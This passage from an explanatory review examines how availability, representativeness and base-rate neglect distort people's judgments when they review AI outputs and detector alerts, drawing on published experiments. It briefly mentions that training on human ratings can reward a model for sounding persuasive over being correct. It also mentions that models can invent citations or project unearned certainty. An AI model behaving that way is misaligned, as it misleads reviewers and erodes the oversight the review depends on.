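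This looks like availability, since a severe error seen a moment ago comes to mind easily. But the evidence that timing matters is weaker than it looks from the averages. The 16 groups had only about 23 people each, and individual groups differed significantly only in the military setting, where people who had just seen a severe error trusted the AI less than people who saw a mild error or none. Freel and colleagues do not list a significant difference between seeing a severe error at the end and seeing one at the start, which is the comparison that would isolate timing. Across both settings, the combined effect of timing and severity was significant at first (p = 0.005), but not after they left out the groups that saw no error (p = 0.08). The second analysis is more informative, because the omitted groups had no error that could be severe or mild.

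Even a solid effect of timing could have causes other than availability. Correct answers after an early error can restore people's trust, but after a late error the session ends. Some participants may also have reasonably wondered whether the AI was getting worse. Freel and colleagues mainly measured trust, so we can't tell whether participants misjudged how often the AI had erred, as availability would predict.

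Trust ratings do not measure checking behavior. Someone who rates their trust in the AI at 2.72 instead of 3.35 might examine the next image more carefully, but the experiment ended without showing another image. Its practical lesson therefore applies only to surveys of trust. An organization that asks reviewers about a system right after a serious failure may get a different answer from one that waits a month, even if the system has not changed. Freel and colleagues also warn that a company could order a system's outputs so that a demonstration ends well.

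### Seen errors and first impressions

The best-known research on how people react to an algorithm's errors predates today's AI. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had people choose whether to stake a bonus on a statistical model's forecasts or on a person's. People who had seen the model forecast and err chose it less often than people who had not, even when they had also seen it outperform the person. Memorable errors might explain part of the result, but people may also have known how often the model erred and been less willing to tolerate errors from a machine.

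*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder reaction in a newer experiment with a generative system. The researchers showed 577 US adults an AI tool making ten diagrams, of which one, three or five failed. Participants could then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents each time it succeeded.

| Failures seen | Value of a try at that success rate | Average bid |
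|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 45 cents | 27 cents |
| 3 of 10 | 35 cents | 24 cents |
| 5 of 10 | 25 cents | 21 cents |

People bid less after seeing more failures, but their bids fell by only 6 cents while the value of a try fell by 20 cents. The comparison is rough, because participants wrote their own instructions for the tool and may have doubted their ability to write them well. Still, the results give no sign that a few extra errors put people off more than they should. Failures on simple diagrams, which ought to be more surprising, did not lower bids significantly more than failures on complex ones.

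Anthis and colleagues showed participants a summary of the tool's error rate before they bid, so nobody had to estimate it from memory. The experiment therefore doesn't test availability. It may suggest a remedy, which is to show reviewers the error rate, but no group bid without the summary, so the experiment can't show that the summary made the difference.

First impressions can matter too. In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI Systems* (Nourani and colleagues, 2021), people used an AI that recognizes activities in cooking videos to check whether cooks were following kitchen rules. People who started with tasks the AI was good at later relied on it too much and made more errors. Those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors but underrated it. The researchers attributed this to anchoring on a first impression. Availability would more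 naturally give the latest errors more influence, as in Freel and colleagues' military setting. Early errors made no meaningful difference in Beck and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because some annotators never noticed them and so couldn't remember them.

### When errors are rare

Reviewers can give a remembered error too much weight. As AI systems improve, reviewers may more often have the opposite problem of seeing so few errors that they stop expecting any.

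Research on visual search, the task of finding an object in a cluttered image, shows what can happen. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools among other objects, much as airport screeners look for weapons in luggage. The rarer the tools were, the larger the share people missed, which researchers call the low-prevalence effect. The last column below applies their miss rates to 1,000 images:

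| Images that contain a tool | Share of tools missed | Tools missed per 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 35 |
| 10% | 16% | 16 |
| 1% | 30% | 3 |

If review worked the same way, reviewers would miss a larger share of errors as the AI improved, but fewer errors would get through overall. Reviewers would also contribute much less, catching only seven errors in 1,000 outputs at a 1% error rate. These numbers may not apply to other kinds of review. A reviewer who recomputes every figure might miss the same share of errors however rare they are.

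The low-prevalence effect fits availability, since people who have hardly ever found a tool have few examples to recall. But people who seldom find anything also tend to stop searching sooner, and they need stronger evidence before they report a find. These explanations are simpler because they don't require people to judge frequency from memory.

People also give rare events too little weight when they learn about them from experience. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) offered people a choice between a certain 3 points and an 80% chance of 4 points. When people read the odds, 36% took the gamble. When they had to learn the odds by trying both options as often as they liked, 88% took it. Most tried the options only a handful of times, so many rarely or never saw the gamble fail. A reviewer learns about an AI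 in much the same way, through a long series of good results with an occasional failure.

Some of the difference in caution among reviewers comes from chance. If 1% of an AI's outputs are wrong and a reviewer has closely checked 50 of them, there is a 61% chance that the reviewer has seen no errors. There is a 31% chance of exactly one, which would suggest an error rate of 2%, twice the true rate. Most reviewers would therefore think the AI more reliable than it is, and a large minority would think it less reliable, without any of them making a mistake of memory or reasoning. Unequal caution is therefore not in itself evidence of availability. To show that availability is at work, researchers would need to find that reviewers misjudge the errors they have actually seen.

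Pooling reviewers' experience would give a much better guide than any one person's memory, because twenty such reviewers have checked 1,000 outputs between them and should have met about ten errors. But the pooled count includes only errors that somebody caught, so it will be too low unless the organization corrects it by planting known errors and measuring how many its reviewers miss.

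## Judging an output by how a good answer usually looks

Even with an accurate count of a system's errors, a reviewer doesn't know which outputs are wrong and has to judge each one. A quick way to do this is by representativeness, which means asking whether the output resembles good work.

Psychologists have tested representativeness many times, mostly with descriptions of invented people. There is less evidence on AI outputs. Studies show that features such as a confident tone can affect people's ratings, but they usually don't show that this happens because the output resembles a typical good answer.

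### The Linda experiment

The most famous test of representativeness concerns an invented woman called Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. As a philosophy student, she cared about discrimination and social justice and joined antinuclear demonstrations. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) asked 142 students which of two statements was more probable: "Linda is a bank teller" or "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement". Eighty-five percent chose the second.

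That answer can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. If 5 in 100 women like Linda are bank tellers, at most 5 can be feminist bank tellers. In general, the probability of A and B together cannot exceed the probability of B alone. Psychologists call this the conjunction rule, and they call violating it the conjunction fallacy.

Tversky and Kahneman argued that people judged by resemblance. Linda sounds like a feminist but not like a bank teller, so adding feminism makes the statement fit her better. They had one group rank eight statements by how closely Linda resembled the typical person in each category, and other groups rank them by probability. The average rankings were almost the same, with a correlation of 0.98.

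Many people still committed the fallacy when the researchers tried to make it easier to avoid. When students were asked which statement they would bet on to win $10, 56% chose the feminist bank teller. In another group, 65% were convinced more by Linda's resemblance to a feminist than by the fact that all feminist bank tellers are bank tellers. Training in statistics helped in one version of the task. When people rated how likely each statement was, 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses committed the fallacy, compared with 82% of undergraduates.

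Knowledge of the subject did not prevent this mistake. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 physicians to rank patients' possible symptoms by probability. One patient had a blood clot in the lungs, which often causes shortness of breath but very rarely partial paralysis. Across five such cases, an average of 91% of the physicians ranked the combination of a typical and an unusual symptom as more probable than the unusual symptom alone. Specialists who review AI outputs may therefore make the same mistake in their own field.

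### The dispute over wording and frequencies

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and others objected that the participants had given a sensible answer to an ambiguous question, since "probable" can also mean "plausible" in everyday use. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, point out that people can answer the question with the conjunction rule alone, without the description of Linda. Listeners normally assume that what they hear is relevant, so they may choose a meaning of "probable" that makes the description matter.

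To test this, they asked 18 students to solve the Linda problem and then explain "probability" to an imaginary person who didn't know the word. Fifteen committed the fallacy, and 12 of those gave no mathematical meaning for the word. In another experiment, people rated how typical Linda was of each category before judging probability. Because they had already used the description to judge typicality, they had less reason to read the probability question as asking about typicality too. The share who committed the fallacy fell from 88% to 59%, and from 82% to 27% among people thinking aloud.

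Gigerenzer also argued that people reason better about frequencies than about the probability of a single case. When Hertwig and Gigerenzer asked 20 students how many of 200 women like Linda fit each description, nobody committed the fallacy.

In *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, Kahneman and Tversky (1996) replied that judgments of frequency are biased too. Anyone who sees both categories side by side can easily notice that one includes the other, but when separate groups each estimated only one, the average was higher for "bank tellers and active feminists" than for "bank tellers". Hertwig answered that "and" can combine two groups instead of narrowing one, as when someone invites "friends and colleagues" to a party.

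Hertwig and Kahneman then agreed to test their predictions together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. In *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (2001), the three had separate groups estimate how many of 100 women like Linda fit a category. Some groups saw the clumsy but clearer phrase "bank tellers and are feminists". *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) repeated the test with 1,032 people.

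| Average estimate out of 100 | "Bank tellers" | "Bank tellers and feminists" | "Bank tellers and are feminists" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001, with one unrelated category | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| 2001, with no other category | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| 2001, with five other categories | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |
| 2021, with no other category | 9.9 | 18.8 | 19.6 |

In 2001, the clearer phrase removed the effect only when people saw no other category. Hertwig accepted that the ambiguity of "and" was just one cause, and Kahneman accepted that some conditions override the heuristic. The much larger 2021 study found the effect with both phrases even without other categories, so the word "and" is probably not the explanation. But the same study found no effect for James, a bohemian character whom people had to imagine as a Republican and an artist. The fallacy therefore depends on the example, and the 85%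 figure is not a general error rate.

In a 1983 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman avoided the ambiguous word "probable" by asking people to bet on rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. People chose a sequence of colors and won $25 if it appeared anywhere in 20 rolls. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another added a green at the start, which made the sequence look more like the die because it contained more green. The longer sequence can't appear without the shorter one, yet 65% of the 125 people who played for real money chose the longer one. Ambiguous wording probably inflates the Linda result, but it doesn't explain this one.

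A reviewer asked whether a summary is "probably right" may take this to mean "plausible", answer that question sensibly, and still approve a wrong summary. Clearer instructions should help that reviewer, but they may not be enough for one who understands the question and still approves a wrong summary because it resembles a good one. Reviewers also usually see only one version of an output, without a less detailed version beside it to show that the details are extra claims.

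### Why extra detail is convincing

Suppose an AI summary says that a supplier lost a contract, and this is 90% likely to be right. A longer version adds that this happened after the supplier missed two deliveries in March. If the added reason is right in 80% of the cases where the supplier did lose the contract, the longer version is only 72% likely to be right. It may still seem more likely than the shorter one, because it gives a cause for the loss and sounds as if its writer had read the file. A summary with five details, each 95% likely to be right if the ones before it are, has only a 77% chance of being entirely right.

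Forecasts have the same problem. After the tennis player Björn Borg won his fifth Wimbledon title in 1980, Tversky and Kahneman asked 93 people about the next final. Of these, 72% thought he was more likely to lose the first set but win the match than to lose the first set. The online essay *Conjunction Fallacy* suggests counting the details that futurists attach to their predictions.

Detail can be real evidence, however. A colleague who mentions two missed deliveries has probably looked at the file, which makes it more likely that the supplier did lose the contract. This doesn't break the conjunction rule, because the rule compares two claims given the same evidence, and here the detail is new evidence. The strength of this evidence depends on how easily the writer could have produced the detail without reading the file. People seldom invent such details, but a language model can produce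 an invented detail as easily as a true one.

### From "is this correct?" to "does this look like correct work?"

Attribute substitution, answering an easier question in place of a harder one, might happen like this when a physician reviews an AI-drafted reply about a drug dose:

1. The physician has to decide whether the dose is right for this patient, which means opening the patient's record.
2. While reading the draft, the physician notices that it sounds like a competent reply. Tversky and Kahneman argue that people routinely make such comparisons as part of understanding a message, even when nobody asks them to.
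3. This impression arrives before the physician has opened the record, and it feels like an answer.
4. The physician approves the draft and sincerely believes that the dose is right.

The impression that an answer is good comes from cues that used to be fairly reliable. People who understand a subject tend to write about it fluently. A long answer suggests thoroughness, and tidy formatting suggests care. A confident tone suggests knowledge, partly because being confidently wrong can damage a person's reputation. Citations suggest that the writer looked something up. The knowledge and care that produced these cues also made the content more likely to be correct.

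A language model can produce the usual signs of a good answer whether or not its facts are right. For example, it can put an invented article into perfect citation format. Its tone can also change while the evidence stays the same. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) examines how models distort certainty when they rewrite text such as scientific findings.

Polish is evidence that work is correct only if it is more common in correct work than in wrong work. Suppose 80% of an analyst's reports are correct, and the analyst polishes 80% of the correct reports but only 30% of the wrong ones. A polished report is then about 91% likely to be correct. Suppose an AI is also right 80% of the time, but polishes 98% of its correct reports and 96% of its wrong ones. A polished report from the AI is still only about 80% likely to be correct. Reviewers who apply what they learned from the analyst will think less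 than a tenth of the AI's polished reports are wrong, when about a fifth are.

### Confident answers and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested how a confident tone affects people who rate model output. The models were much weaker than today's, but the raters' behavior is still relevant. The researchers gave the models hidden instructions to sound authoritative or unsure, or to use complex or simple language. Crowdworkers marked the errors in 1,500 outputs. As a benchmark, the researchers labeled a sample of 300 themselves for each type of error.

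The crowdworkers missed many factual errors, especially in the assertive answers. They also marked more factual errors in the cautious answers than in answers written without a style instruction, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious ones when they labelled the answers themselves. Assertiveness correlated at 0.68 with other crowdworkers' scores for overall quality.

The experiment did not hold accuracy fixed. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. The instruction to sound unsure also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. The researchers left refusals out of the main analysis and compared the crowdworkers with the benchmark to allow for real differences in accuracy, but they acknowledge that their own labels were not strictly unbiased. A cleaner test would present the same correct and incorrect claims in both a confident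 and a cautious style, and count how many errors people catch in each.

An earlier part of the study suggests that people's general impression of an answer can influence how they judge its facts. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters an answer that belonged to a different request. The mismatch made the answer irrelevant but no less accurate, and the instructions said to judge facts regardless of the request. Raters still marked more factual errors in these answers. The researchers suspect that raters formed a low opinion of the whole answer and then assumed it contained mistakes. When crowdworkers gave a single score for overall quality, factual errors lowered it much less than a refusal to answer did.

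Training a model on such ratings can reward it for being persuasive rather than correct.

In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), English, German and Chinese speakers rated the accuracy of a false statement from 1 to 5, before and after reading a model's response to it. The responses differed in how directly they disagreed and in whether they mixed disagreement with affirmation. These differences affected whether people lowered their ratings, although the statement was false in every case. But the responses came from real models, so they may also have differed in other ways.

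### Looking right and reading easily

An answer that looks like expert work is not always easy to read. A dense legal memo may look like a good lawyer's work but be hard to follow, while a chatty explanation of the same case may be easy to follow but look nothing like a lawyer's work. People should trust the memo more if they judge by resemblance to expert work, and the explanation more if they judge by ease of reading.

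In Hosking and colleagues' study, answers that people rated as more complex tended to get higher quality scores (correlation 0.53). This fits a preference for answers that resemble expert writing better than a preference for answers that are easy to read. But complex answers also tended to sound more assertive and contained fewer factual errors, so people may have preferred them for other reasons.

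*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) also found no sign that ease of reading made answers more convincing. In an experiment with about 400 people, an AI assistant's answers varied in warmth and in how much they referred to the user's situation. Warmth and personal references both made the answers easier to read, and the personal references added 21 words on average. Neither readability nor length predicted how much the answers persuaded people. This is a weak test, because the analysis controlled for warmth and personal context and so could only detect an effect from the remaining differences in readability.

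To separate the two explanations, researchers could write the same correct and incorrect claims in four versions, varying whether the text is easy to read and whether it is typical of expert work. As a related precaution, *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review of recurring habits in model writing, recommends that evaluators score readability and faithfulness to the content separately and report length.

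### When surface cues are worth using

Surface cues can carry information about accuracy, so ignoring them altogether would be a mistake. In Hosking and colleagues' study, the complex answers contained fewer factual errors, according to the researchers' own labels. But the crowdworkers' estimates of factual errors did not vary significantly with complexity, so the workers seem to have made too little use of this cue.

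Experienced people may also judge quality better from an overall impression than from a checklist. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) varied the instructions given to the model Claude Opus 4.6 to produce work at three levels of quality on 30 legal tasks. Practicing attorneys either compared two drafts or scored drafts against a list of criteria. Attorneys who compared drafts directly picked the one that was meant to be better 67% of the time, while the checklist scores ranked it higher 54% of the time. Comparing drafts also took less than half as long as scoring them.

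But the attorneys may have been responding to polish as well as substance, since instructions that improve a draft may also make it look better. Yang and colleagues warn that raters can agree because they rely on the same surface cues. High agreement therefore does not prove that reviewers checked the content, even if they never saw each other's answers.

Cues can also be more useful in one direction than the other. In the example of the AI that polishes nearly everything, 800 of 1,000 reports would be correct and 200 wrong. Of these, 16 correct reports and 8 wrong ones would be unpolished. A third of the unpolished reports are therefore wrong, compared with a fifth of all reports, so an unpolished report deserves a closer look. But a reviewer who checked only the unpolished reports would miss 192 of the 200 wrong ones.

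An organization has to test, for each system and task, whether a cue is informative. It could compare the correct and incorrect outputs in a sample that experts have checked. *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (2026) describes this kind of test on radiology questions, comparing the lengths of correct and incorrect answers produced under the same conditions. If correct and incorrect answers are about the same length, reviewers should give length no weight.

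### Expecting an AI to err like a human expert

People may also compare an AI with a human expert. Someone who can restructure a company's debt can almost certainly add up a column of figures, because difficult skills usually build on easier ones. A reviewer who has seen an AI handle the difficult part of a job may therefore assume that it got the easy part right.

AI systems don't always follow this pattern. They can fail at tasks people find easy while succeeding at tasks people find hard, which Anthis and colleagues call the "jagged frontier." Some language models, for instance, could use dozens of languages but miscounted the letters in common words.

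Suppose an AI writes reports that each contain a legal analysis and a date calculation. It gets the analysis wrong in 3% of reports and the date wrong in 6%. A reviewer with time for only one check might choose the analysis because a person would be more likely to get that wrong. That reviewer will find at most half as many errors as one who checks the date. Checking the analysis could still be the better choice if errors there do much more harm.

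Anthis and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which people thought a system was less accurate when it failed at tasks described as easy. In their own experiment with the diagram tool, people bid an average of 23 cents after seeing it fail on the simplest diagrams and 25 cents after seeing it fail on the most complex ones, a difference that was not significant.

The failures on simple diagrams did lower people's general expectations of AI slightly more than the failures on complex ones, according to questionnaires before and after the task (p = 0.036). Among people who rarely read or watched anything about AI, those who saw five failures on simple diagrams also bid less than those who saw five on complex ones. The second result came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs a separate test.

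Average bids can't show whether people carry over success on hard tasks to easy ones. Participants who had seen the AI succeed only on complex diagrams might have bid more on new complex diagrams and less on new simple ones, which would leave their average unchanged. A direct test would check whether they bid high on new simple diagrams. The experiment also made the pattern easy to spot, because it presented the diagrams roughly in order of difficulty. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may not mind an AI whose errors differ from a human's if they can learn where it fails. Learning this would be harder for a reviewer whose AI errs in less obvious places.

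### Judging what an AI has learned

People may answer an easier question even when an explanation shows them what an AI relied on. Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, had 59 people evaluate a simulated AI that classified pictures of trespassers near railway tracks as dangerous or not. As an explanation of each decision, participants saw five other pictures that the AI treated as similar. If the person stood equally close to the tracks in all five, the AI had used distance. If all five had the same background, the AI had used the background, which is unrelated to danger here, so it might fail at a new location.

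The participants should therefore have rated the AI lower when the background stayed the same. An instruction video had even warned them that too much similarity could mean the AI would not work on other images. Their average ratings, out of 100, were as follows:

| Feature | Same in all five pictures | Varied |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction the person faced | 58.4 | 50.2 |
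| What the person was doing | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

People sensibly gave higher ratings when the AI had used the three relevant features, but they did not mark it down for using the background, which made only a small, non-significant difference. Only 5 of the 59 participants clearly preferred varied backgrounds, while 14 clearly preferred the same background. When the distance varied, which meant the AI had missed the most important feature, people rated it higher if the background matched.

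Müller and Klausing suggest that the participants answered a simpler question. They may have asked which features of the pictures matter for danger, rather than what the AI had learned, and ignored the background because it doesn't affect danger. In an earlier study by Müller, people knew that an AI was designed only to detect people, not danger, but still rated it lower when the people it missed were in danger.

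The experiment didn't test this account, and the researchers offer others. Participants may have wanted at least something in the pictures to match, or found differences in the relevant features easier to see against a constant background. They were also novices evaluating a simulated system, so railway or AI experts might do better. A follow-up study could ask people to predict whether the AI would still work at a different railway. Those who expected it to fail but still rated it highly would have understood the explanation but answered a different question when rating the AI. Anyone who expected it to work would have missed the point of the explanation.

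## Base rates and small samples in alerts and audits

Reviewers who judge by resemblance can overlook how common a kind of output is. This matters for alerts, where a reviewer decides whether an output flagged by a detector is really harmful. Reviewers can also overlook how many outputs a conclusion is based on, which matters for audits that use a sample.

Psychologists have used puzzles to study how people neglect base rates and trust small samples too much. A few small experiments have also examined base-rate neglect with AI systems. The evidence on small samples comes from puzzles about births and colored balls, so applying it to AI audits is an inference.

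### The engineers and the lawyers

Tversky and Kahneman gave participants short personality sketches, supposedly drawn at random from a group of 100 engineers and lawyers, and asked how likely each person was to be an engineer. Some participants read that the group had 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, while others read the reverse. For any sketch, the odds that the person was an engineer should have been about 5.4 times as high in the first case (70/30 divided by 30/70), but both sets of participants gave essentially the same answers.

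One sketch described Dick, a married man of 30 with no children, who was able, motivated and popular with his colleagues. None of this helps to tell an engineer from a lawyer, so the probability that Dick was an engineer was the share of engineers in the group, 70% or 30%. Participants put it at 50% in both cases. Without a sketch, they correctly answered 70% or 30%. They knew how to use the base rate but dropped it once they had a description to compare with their idea of an engineer, which psychologists call base-rate neglect.

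A flagged output is like one of these sketches. A reply that mentions poisons resembles a harmful reply just as strongly whether one reply in two is harmful or one in 50.

### An alert when 2% of outputs are harmful

Suppose 2% of a system's outputs are harmful. A detector catches 90% of these, and also wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones. In 1,000 outputs, the counts are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
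|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 116 | 884 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 116 flagged outputs are harmful, or about 16%. In general, if *b* is the base rate of harm, *d* the share of harmful outputs that the detector catches and *f* the share of harmless ones that it flags, the share of flagged outputs that are harmful is

*bd* ÷ [*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*]

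A reviewer who ignores the fact that only 2% of outputs are harmful is likely to confuse the share of harmful outputs that are flagged with the share of flagged outputs that are harmful. Because the detector flags 90% of harmful outputs, the reviewer may assume that a flagged output is 90% likely to be harmful, and so expect about 104 of the 116 flagged outputs to be harmful. Blocking all 116 would stop 18 harmful outputs and 98 harmless ones, for an overcorrection rate of 10%. Even a reviewer who reads each output may judge doubtful ones harmful because the detector flagged them.

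The alert is still useful. A flagged output is nearly eight times as likely to be harmful as an average one, and a reviewer who reads all 116 flagged outputs will find 18 of the 20 harmful ones, compared with two or three in 116 outputs picked at random. An alert is therefore a good reason to read an output, but a poor reason to block it unread, because the other 98 flagged outputs are harmless.

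Positive results from the same detector can be far more reliable in one setting than in another, depending on how common the target is. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* (Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel, 2026) gives an example from Germany's public health institute. A rapid COVID test detected 80% of infections and gave a false positive for 2% of uninfected people. When 5 in 10,000 people were infected, only 2% of positive results were correct. When 1,000 in 10,000 were infected, about 82% were correct.

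### Percentages, counts and experience

The confusion also occurs among people learning to build such detectors. Mike and Hazzan (2022), in *Base rate neglect in computer science education*, asked 98 people in introductory machine-learning courses about an algorithm that recognizes every photo of a lion but also flags 5% of photos of other animals. One photo in 1,000 shows a lion, so a flagged photo has about a 2% chance of showing one. 39% of the learners chose this answer from the seven offered, and 32% chose 95%.

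Medical training doesn't reliably help either. Hefter and colleagues gave 30 physicians and 56 students eight problems about the meaning of a positive test. Depending on the problem, 65% to 93% of answers were wrong, and people were often confident in their wrong answers. The physicians did not do significantly better than the students. Specialists and senior physicians did better than residents, but that comparison is based on only 30 people.

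People do better with natural frequencies, which are counts from a single group of cases, like those in the table above. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, cite a meta-analysis in which this format raised correct answers from 4% to 24%. In their own experiment, many of those who still failed had turned the counts back into percentages. A diagram can help further. *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning* reports 6% correct answers with percentages in text, 42% with counts in text and 60% with counts in a tree diagram. The gain also appears outside medicine. In *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers*, counts raised correct answers from 20% to 39%.

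Mike and Hazzan found a smaller gain. They gave a second group of 153 learners both the lion question and a version with counts, about an algorithm that detects diseased tomato plants. The learners got the lion question right 50% of the time and the tomato question right 58% of the time. But the counts came from different totals ("5 out of 100 healthy bushes" and "1 out of 1,000 bushes"), so the learners still had to combine them. It would have been easier to read that out of 1,000 bushes, the algorithm flags the one diseased bush and about 50 healthy ones.

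People can also learn a base rate from experience. *Evidencing How Experience and Problem Format Affect Probabilistic Reasoning Through Interaction Analysis* notes that people's judgments tend to be accurate when they learn the probabilities from a sequence of events. But Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2024) found in *Mental Models and Learning* that experience works less well if people already think they know the answer. Their task was equivalent to interpreting a test that is right 80% of the time, for a disease that affects 15% of people. A positive result means a 41% chance of disease. Participants made 200 judgments and learned the truth after each one.

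| What participants received | Average answer after 200 rounds (correct: 41%) |
|---|---|
| The 15% and 80% figures | 54% |
| The figures, and a message after round one that their answer was wrong | 43% |
| The figures, and a running summary of past results | 44% |
| Neither figure | 46% |

Participants in the first row had started at 64%, so 200 rounds of feedback removed less than half of the error. People who never saw the figures did better because they had to learn from the results. When participants could stop looking at the results, about half of those who knew the figures stopped within 20 rounds, compared with 6% of those who didn't.

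A reviewer who has read that a detector "catches 90% of harmful outputs" may likewise learn little from months of alerts. With a running count of how many past flags were right, the reviewer could directly estimate how likely a new flag is to be right. As with a log of caught errors, the count helps only if someone independently checks which flags were right.

### False alarms and flags that are too common

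Repeated false alarms can instead lead a reviewer to dismiss alerts by reflex, like the nurse who had stopped believing sepsis warnings. In the example, 84% of flags are false, and there is about a 19% chance that ten in a row will be false. Dismissing every flag handles 98% of all outputs correctly, compared with 90% for blocking every flagged output, but it lets through all 20 harmful outputs.

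Shavit (2026), in *Two base rates, two weights*, points out that two base rates are involved in this kind of judgment. One is how common the outcome is (2% of outputs are harmful), and the other is how common the cue is (11.6% of outputs are flagged). To get from "90% of harmful outputs are flagged" to the share of flagged outputs that are harmful, a reviewer has to multiply by the first and divide by the second:

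90% × 2% ÷ 11.6% ≈ 16%

Leaving out the first step is the classic form of base-rate neglect, and leaving out the second makes a detector that flags a lot look better than it is. Shavit cites an experiment in which an outcome followed a frequent cue 59% of the time and a rare cue 81% of the time, yet people judged the outcome more likely after the frequent cue. Shavit proposes that people get the two corrections wrong independently of each other. Nobody has tested this yet, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on it.

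*Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026) gives an example of the second problem. An AI checked scenes in AI-generated video ads for mistakes in how they showed the product. It flagged 91% of the scenes that human reviewers later marked as wrong, but it also flagged 70% of all scenes. Flagging that many at random would have caught about 70% of the wrong ones. Even the 91% may be too high, because the reviewers saw the AI's findings before they marked the scenes.

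The average share of flags that are false can hide large differences between cases, just as an AI's average accuracy can. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested AI reviewers on scientific papers and used a panel to judge their criticisms. On papers without planted errors, the panel judged 3% of the leading systems' general criticisms to be false. For criticisms of the mathematics, the figure was 30% in astrophysics papers and 67% in machine-learning papers.

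A stricter threshold reduces false alarms, but the remaining ones may be harder to recognize. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) examined this with face recognition, where a false positive is a match between two different people. At the strictest setting, the software made fewer false matches, but reviewers' detection rate for them fell by more than half compared with lower settings. The remaining false matches are presumably between people who look very alike. This problem is separate from the tendency to miss things because they are rare.

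### An AI trained on too many cases of a rare disease

An AI's own estimates can also reflect the wrong base rate. Developers often train detectors on extra examples of a rare problem, because a realistic sample would contain so few. Suppose a detector learned from data in which half the outputs were harmful, and it gives an output a 90% chance of being harmful, or odds of 9 to 1. If only 2% of outputs are harmful in actual use, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 49, or about 16%. A reviewer who neglects the base rate is unlikely to notice that the 90% estimate is too high.

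von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, studied what happens when people work with an AI trained on such data. They recruited 46 adults in the UK, most with little medical or AI expertise, to diagnose invented patients with a cold, influenza or dengue fever. Participants read that the cold was the most common human disease, that influenza was common and that dengue was very rare, with only six locally acquired cases reported in Europe. For each patient they saw ten symptoms, none of which pointed clearly to one disease. They chose a diagnosis, saw the AI's and could then change their own.

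Each participant worked with two AI models in random order, with 60 patients for each. The researchers trained one model on equal numbers of the three diseases, and the other on data in which about 90% of the cases were dengue. This class imbalance made the second model diagnose dengue far too often. The researchers selected 30 correct and 30 incorrect diagnoses from each model so that participants would see the same accuracy from both.

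They measured appropriate reliance using only patients for whom the person and the AI first disagreed and one of them was right:

Relative AI reliance = wrong first answers changed to the AI's correct one ÷ all cases where the person was wrong and the AI right

Relative self-reliance = correct first answers kept ÷ all cases where the person was right and the AI wrong

Someone who always chose correctly between their own answer and the AI's would score 1 on both AI reliance and self-reliance. With the balanced model, participants averaged 0.55 for AI reliance and 0.58 for self-reliance. With the unbalanced one, self-reliance rose to 0.75 but AI reliance fell to 0.12. People followed the unbalanced AI in 12% of the cases where it would have corrected them, and gave up their own correct answer in 25% of the cases where the AI's was wrong. They were more skeptical, but no better at telling good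 advice from bad. Von Felten and colleagues think people noticed that the AI often diagnosed dengue and stopped listening to it even when it was right.

To measure base-rate neglect, the researchers counted how often participants chose each disease. Before seeing any advice, participants chose influenza about as often as a cold, which suggests that they neglected the difference between those two base rates. They chose dengue less often, and the researchers conclude that they did not neglect its rarity. But according to the regression, participants still diagnosed dengue about 63 times for every 100 colds, which is far too often for a disease with six locally acquired cases in a continent.

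Advice from the balanced model lowered this figure to about 50, while advice from the unbalanced model raised it from about 70 to 110. Participants also chose dengue more often as they saw more patients with the unbalanced model, even in their first answers. The researchers call this a compound bias, in which the AI's error reinforces the human one.

The low score for AI reliance should be interpreted cautiously. The researchers generated equal numbers of patients with each disease, so the invented patients did not match the base rates that participants had read about. A participant who took dengue's rarity seriously had good reason to reject a dengue diagnosis, but this counted as too little reliance whenever the patient did have dengue. Von Felten and colleagues also acknowledge that anchoring could explain part of the shift toward dengue. They added the analysis of change over time after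 preregistering the study, so that result in particular needs replication.

### The two hospitals

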